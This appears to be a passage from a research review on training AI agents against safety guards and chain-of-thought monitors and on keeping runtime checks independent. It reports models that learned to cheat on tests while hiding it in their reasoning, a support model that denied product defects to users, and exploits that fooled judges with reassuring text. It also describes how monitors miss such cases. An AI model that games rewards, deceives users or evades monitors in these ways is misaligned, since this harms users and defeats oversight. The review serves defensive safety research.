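The researchers then trained the model further, without using the monitor or any labels for cheating. The model wrote several attempts at each problem, and the reward measured how much an attempt's own reasoning helped predict its answer:

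reward = [log P(answer | its own reasoning) − log(average P(answer | each attempt's reasoning))] / length of the answer.

If an answer is equally likely after every attempt's reasoning, the reward is 0, because the reasoning doesn't help predict what the model will do. If, in a group of eight attempts, an answer instead has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other seven, the average is about 0.19 and the reward, before dividing by length, is about 1.45. A model that writes the same harmless plan before honest and dishonest answers therefore gets little reward.

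A model could also earn this reward by developing a private code that links its reasoning to its answers. To discourage this, the researchers limited how far training could change the answers the model gave after a given piece of reasoning. The table shows the results with and without this limit.

| Model | Answers that cheat | Correct answers | Monitor's recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
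| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Repaired with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the limit, undetected cheats fell from about 85% of all answers to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor recovered only partly and still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats. Removing the limit raised recall further but produced five times as many false alarms and cut the number of correct answers by more than half.

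The same method worked better on a customer-support model that had learned to hide product defects. The model denied a defect in 55.6% of relevant conversations before the repair and 24.5% afterwards, while the monitor's recall on these denials rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

Another approach is to reward a model directly for informative reasoning. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three training methods, one of which used a language model's judgments of the reasoning and answers as a reward. All three generally made the reasoning easier to monitor. However, Fu, Li and colleagues show that a common measure gives only an upper limit on how often a monitor detects behaviour caused by a change to the prompt. In one test, a score based on this upper limit rose by 12.5 points while one based on the lower limit fell by 6.2, so it is unclear whether detection improved.

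Such training could make a guard that reads an agent's reasoning more useful, but it would not directly help a guard that reads only tool calls. Anwar and colleagues also worked with models that researchers had deliberately taught to conceal their behaviour. They did not test whether the recovered accuracy would last if a developer used the monitor as a training penalty again.

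## How can training and runtime checks be kept independent?

A runtime guard adds the most protection when it catches violations that the training guard missed. Using a second model may not be enough, since Wong and colleagues found that even judges not used in training lost accuracy. The runtime guard's training data and inputs also matter. The table compares four options.

| Option | Errors it can separate | Errors that may remain shared | Main cost |
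|---|---|---|---|
| Another model trained on the same data | Quirks of one model and one training run | Wrong labels, missing kinds of risk | Training and hosting a second model |
| Another model family and other data | Also wrong labels and gaps in the examples | Mistakes that any reader of the same text might make | New labelled data |
| A held-out guard, used only at runtime or only for evaluation | Errors that the agent learned to exploit in the training guard | Errors the two guards had in common from the start | Its verdicts cannot be used to improve the agent |
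| A check on different evidence, such as the final state of files or accounts | Errors caused by misleading text | Harm that leaves no trace in that evidence | A simulator or access to records, and often a late verdict |

A developer can combine these options, for example by choosing a guard from another model family and also keeping it out of training.

### Why different weights may not be enough

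Suppose a developer trains an agent with the four-billion-parameter AgentDoG guard and deploys it behind StepGuard. The two guards have different weights but similar origins. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory worked on both guards, which started from Qwen models and learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-5.4. StepGuard's data generator also takes its risk types from ATBench, the laboratory's benchmark.

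Each of these similarities could give the guards the same blind spot. If the list of risks has no category for submitting work under another person's name, neither guard is likely to have been trained on such a case. If every simulated leak goes by email, both may miss leaks through calendar invitations. If GPT-5.4 gives a wrong explanation of why an action is harmless, both may learn the mistake. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data may inherit gaps and errors from the model that wrote it and from the list of risks.

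A guard model can sometimes still recognize kinds of risk that were missing from its training data. In one test, Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard on only two of ATBench's eight risk sources. It correctly judged 74.9% of cases from the other six, compared with 76.8% for a version trained on all eight and 49.6% for the original model. But all eight sources come from one benchmark, so the result is weaker evidence about dangers that the benchmark's designers did not think of.

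Guards built from the same model can also make very different errors. Zheng and colleagues compared the first version of the AgentDoG guard with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model it was built from. The guard caught 98.8% of unsafe cases but wrongly flagged 73.5% of safe ones. Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught only 22.2% of unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 1.1% of safe ones.

A developer can tell from recall alone how much two guards' errors overlap only if the figures are extreme. In the same comparison, TS-Guard missed 25.3% of unsafe cases and the AgentDoG guard missed 1.2%, so the AgentDoG guard could have shared at most about 5% of TS-Guard's misses. However, the AgentDoG guard missed so few by flagging nearly three quarters of the safe cases as well. A developer choosing a second guard therefore needs to compare the two guards' verdicts case by case.

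### Reading different evidence

Two otherwise independent guards can still make the same mistake if they read the same misleading text. Wong and colleagues looked for features that were more common in exploits that fooled their main judge. One was a block of explanation after the code, which appeared in 5% of exploits when there was no monitor and 29% when the judge supplied a penalty. Another was a set of labelled test results printed by the code, which rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature was only weakly related to the judge's errors, but reassuring text of this kind could mislead judges from any model family. The explanation would not affect a program that runs the original tests.

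*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested the value of separate evidence on simulated payments. Zanolini paired each of four small models from different families with each of three records to make twelve monitors. The records were an invoice email, the company's own vendor record and the vendor's website. Attacks that reliably led monitors to approve a fraud affected only those that read the same record, whatever their model family. Requiring approval from monitors that had read at least two different records blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% and was no safer.

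All twelve monitors also read the agent's explanation of the payment. Misleading notes in this explanation made monitors from every family reject correct payments. When Zanolini hid the explanation, these rejections fell to about their usual level. A guard that needs only the recipient, the amount and the user's request may therefore be more independent if it never reads the agent's explanation.

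### Defining failure by its outcome

A check can also ignore what the agent wrote and look at what happened. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, used outcomes to train a guard called ReGuard. They define failure as a state of the world, such as a collision or a shopping cart that costs more than the user's budget. A margin function, ℓ, measures how far a state s is from failure. For the cart, it is

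ℓ(s) = budget − cart total.

A negative margin means failure. ReGuard estimates whether the agent can still avoid it by approximating

V = max over policies ( min over time ℓ(sₜ) ).

The inner part finds the lowest margin the agent would reach under each way it could act from now on. The outer part selects the way of acting with the highest of these lowest margins. If V is negative, the agent can no longer avoid failure.

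In the shopping task, the agent can make only a few changes before checkout, and success depends on the final total. Suppose the cart contains $80 of goods, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove two more items. The two most expensive cost $20 and $15, so removing both would leave $45, a margin of $5. If the agent removes a $5 item first, the lowest total it can still reach is $55, a margin of −$5. A good guard should overrule the $5 removal, even though removing an item from an over-budget cart looks harmless.

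The researchers trained ReGuard, a one-billion-parameter language model, by reinforcement learning in simulators. It estimates the value of the agent's proposed action and, if the value is negative, substitutes its own. A guard that can only block the agent's actions is of little use in a moving car, where doing nothing can cause a crash.

In one test, several models steered a simulated car past two obstacles. All of them relied on a written description of the scene, except a controller with full information. Pandya and colleagues also trained language models on two sets of judgments of single actions, one from the full-information controller and one from a language model.

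| Model steering the car | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with full information | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Language model trained on the controller's judgments | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Language model trained on a language model's judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The two models that were trained on judgments used the same learning method, so the gap between 81.9% and 44.4% shows how much the source of the training signal can matter. The gap would probably be smaller for ordinary tool use, because language models were poor judges of driving and may be better at recognising a leaked password.

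ReGuard also made errors as a monitor. It wrongly flagged about 1% of the actions from which the car could still recover, but it flagged only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery attempt failed, because it overestimated its ability to recover. In the shopping task, it kept the cart within budget in seven of eight cases, compared with five for the model it was built from. GPT-4o also succeeded in seven cases without special training, and eight cases are too few to rank the models.

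Pandya and colleagues note that their method needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which many agent tasks lack. ReGuard also learned one fixed definition of failure. Its evidence is fully independent of the text only in training, because at runtime it reads a written description of the world. A false description could mislead it, as it could any other guard.

### Outcome checks in training, a guard at runtime

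In the email task, an outcome check could be a short program that searches all outgoing messages, calendar invitations and uploads for the dummy passwords. It would catch the calendar leak that a guard might miss. The check would often come too late to stop a leak at runtime, but it could still score training attempts.

This suggests using outcome checks for the training reward and a guard to block actions at runtime. The agent then never learns from the guard's verdicts, so training gives it no direct incentive to exploit the guard's errors. The developer has to write the outcome checks, but the simulators in *AgentDoG 1.5* already track mock files and emails to measure task success.

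Outcome checks can miss violations too. The search would not find passwords that the agent had encoded or leaked through a channel the simulator does not record. It would also miss failed attempts to send passwords, which a guard that reads the tool calls could detect, so the developer may want to judge some actions as well as outcomes.

The developer could detect some encoded leaks by repeating the task with different dummy passwords and keeping everything else the same, including the random choices in the agent's sampling. If the outgoing messages change, they must depend on the passwords.

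*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) studies properties like this, which cannot be determined from a single run. Monitors that only imagined a second run scored 50.4%, about the same as chance. With the same rule and an actual second run, they scored 90.0%. Xu's benchmark also shows the value of a different kind of check. Two advanced language models approved an early version, but a simple statistical test then found a bias that invalidated three of the findings.

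### Keeping a held-out guard held out

A guard is held out only while its verdicts do not influence the agent's weights. A held-out guard can protect users directly by blocking violations at runtime, or it can be used only in evaluation, where it measures safety without blocking anything. The same guard can serve both purposes, but a low flag rate in evaluation would then be weak evidence about the violations it misses at runtime.

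A runtime guard can influence training indirectly. A developer might collect successful tasks from deployment and train the next version of the agent to imitate them. If the guard blocked some attempts, its verdicts affected which tasks succeeded and therefore which ones entered the training data.

Using the guard to choose between finished agents also makes it less independent, though far less than using it as a training reward. Choosing one of eight saved versions conveys at most as much information as three yes-or-no answers. Rewarding 100,000 attempts with yes-or-no verdicts could convey up to 100,000 such answers, which gives the agent many more chances to learn where the guard is wrong.

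Even a held-out guard can become outdated as the agent changes. Sometimes the developer only needs to adjust its threshold. If the guard used to give leaks an 80% probability of being unsafe but now gives them 40%, while safe actions remain near 10%, lowering the threshold from 50% to 30% would restore its recall.

If the guard now gives leaks and safe actions similar scores, the developer has to retrain it on labelled attempts from the new agent, much as Wong and colleagues improved their probe with examples from the task itself. But if 2% of attempts are unsafe and no existing check finds them, people would have to review about 5,000 attempts to collect 100 unsafe ones.

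Updating the guard keeps it independent as long as the agent is not trained on its new verdicts. Suppose an agent trained on guard A still commits 20 violations in 1,000 tasks, all of which A misses, and a held-out guard B catches 18 of them. With B at runtime, two violations get through instead of all 20.

The developer might add B's 18 catches to A's training data and train the agent again until it no longer commits those violations. In the best case, the agent then commits only the two violations that B misses, so two still get through with B at runtime. The agent is safer in places where no guard runs, but B now catches nothing. B is also no longer independent of training, even though it never supplied a reward directly, so the developer would need a new held-out guard to check the result.

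### What developers have disclosed

Training and runtime checks can also lose their independence by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines a case at OpenAI in which graders used to train the GPT-5.4 models mistakenly received the models' chain of thought. This may have given the models an incentive to write reasoning that scored well, which could have made the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

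OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. Its measure of how well monitors could use the reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers this moderately strong evidence against serious damage, because it rules out a very large effect. A smaller loss could still have gone unnoticed.

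OpenAI researchers have also deliberately put a monitor into the reward. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper, they used a language model to read the reasoning of coding agents. With only a little optimisation against the monitor, the agents became more capable and better aligned. However, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that the agents also learned to cheat without making it obvious in their reasoning.

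Using judges of final outputs is much more common. According to the same post, leading alignment training methods reward outputs that look good to a human or an AI judge. Its author guesses that Anthropic trains Claude's character this way, but adds that the company has published few recent details. The post quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who describes the current convention as training on a model's behaviour but not on its chain of thought.

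These accounts concern graders and experimental monitors, so they do not show whether a developer also rewards its agents with the verdicts of the guard it deploys. Developers could answer this by stating, for each runtime guard, whether its weights, verdicts, logs or training data were used in any way to train the agent. They could also state what each training grader could read.

### The missing experiment

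The main experiments on tool-using agents did not measure the guard's recall after training. A forum commenter on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposed a general test. Researchers would train a model against one of several methods of detecting misbehaviour, then measure how much less the model misbehaves and how much worse the other methods become at detecting the remaining misbehaviour.

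Applying the experiment to guards would require two agents, trained from the same model on the same tasks for the same length of time. Only one would receive guard A's verdicts as part of its reward. The researchers would then run each agent with no guard, with guard A and with a held-out guard B. People or outcome checks that rely on neither guard would label the unsafe actions.

The table uses invented numbers to show what the results might look like for 1,000 tasks if an agent does not try again after a guard blocks it.

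| Result | Agent trained without a guard reward | Agent trained with A |
|---|---|---|
| Violations with no guard | 200 | 40 |
| Violations that get past A | 40 | 30 |
| Violations that get past B | 50 | 16 |
| A's recall | 80% | 25% |
| B's recall | 75% | 60% |
| A's misses that B also misses | 20 of 40 | 15 of 30 |

In this example, training on guard A reduces the agent's violations from 200 to 40 when there is no runtime guard. When A is also the runtime guard, training reduces the violations that get through by much less, from 40 to 30. Guard B lets through only 16 of the trained agent's violations, so it is the better runtime guard for that agent, although A was better before training.

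B has lost some accuracy too. It misses 16 of the trained agent's 40 violations, but would have missed only 10 with its original recall of 75%. It also misses half of the 30 violations that A misses. If it missed 28 of them, replacing A with B would achieve almost nothing.

The researchers would have to label a sample of all attempts, including those that neither guard flags. If they reviewed only the trained agent's attempts that A or B had flagged, they would find 25 of the 40 violations and overlook the 15 that both guards miss. Since B catches 24 of those 25, its recall would appear to be 96% when it is really 60%.

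A thousand tasks would also be too few. If they produced 40 violations and B caught 24, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 45% to 74%. With ten times as many tasks, the margin of error would shrink to about five percentage points. The researchers would also need several training runs for each agent.

Recall should be measured by having both guards separately judge the same recorded attempts. Live runs would show what happens when a blocked agent tries another route, and how many legitimate tasks each guard prevents the agent from finishing.

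A's recall might fall on the agent trained with A's verdicts because that agent learned to exploit A's errors, or because any safety training leaves behind violations that A tends to miss. Training a third agent with B's verdicts would help distinguish these explanations. If A's recall stayed high on that agent while B's fell sharply, the first explanation would be much more likely.
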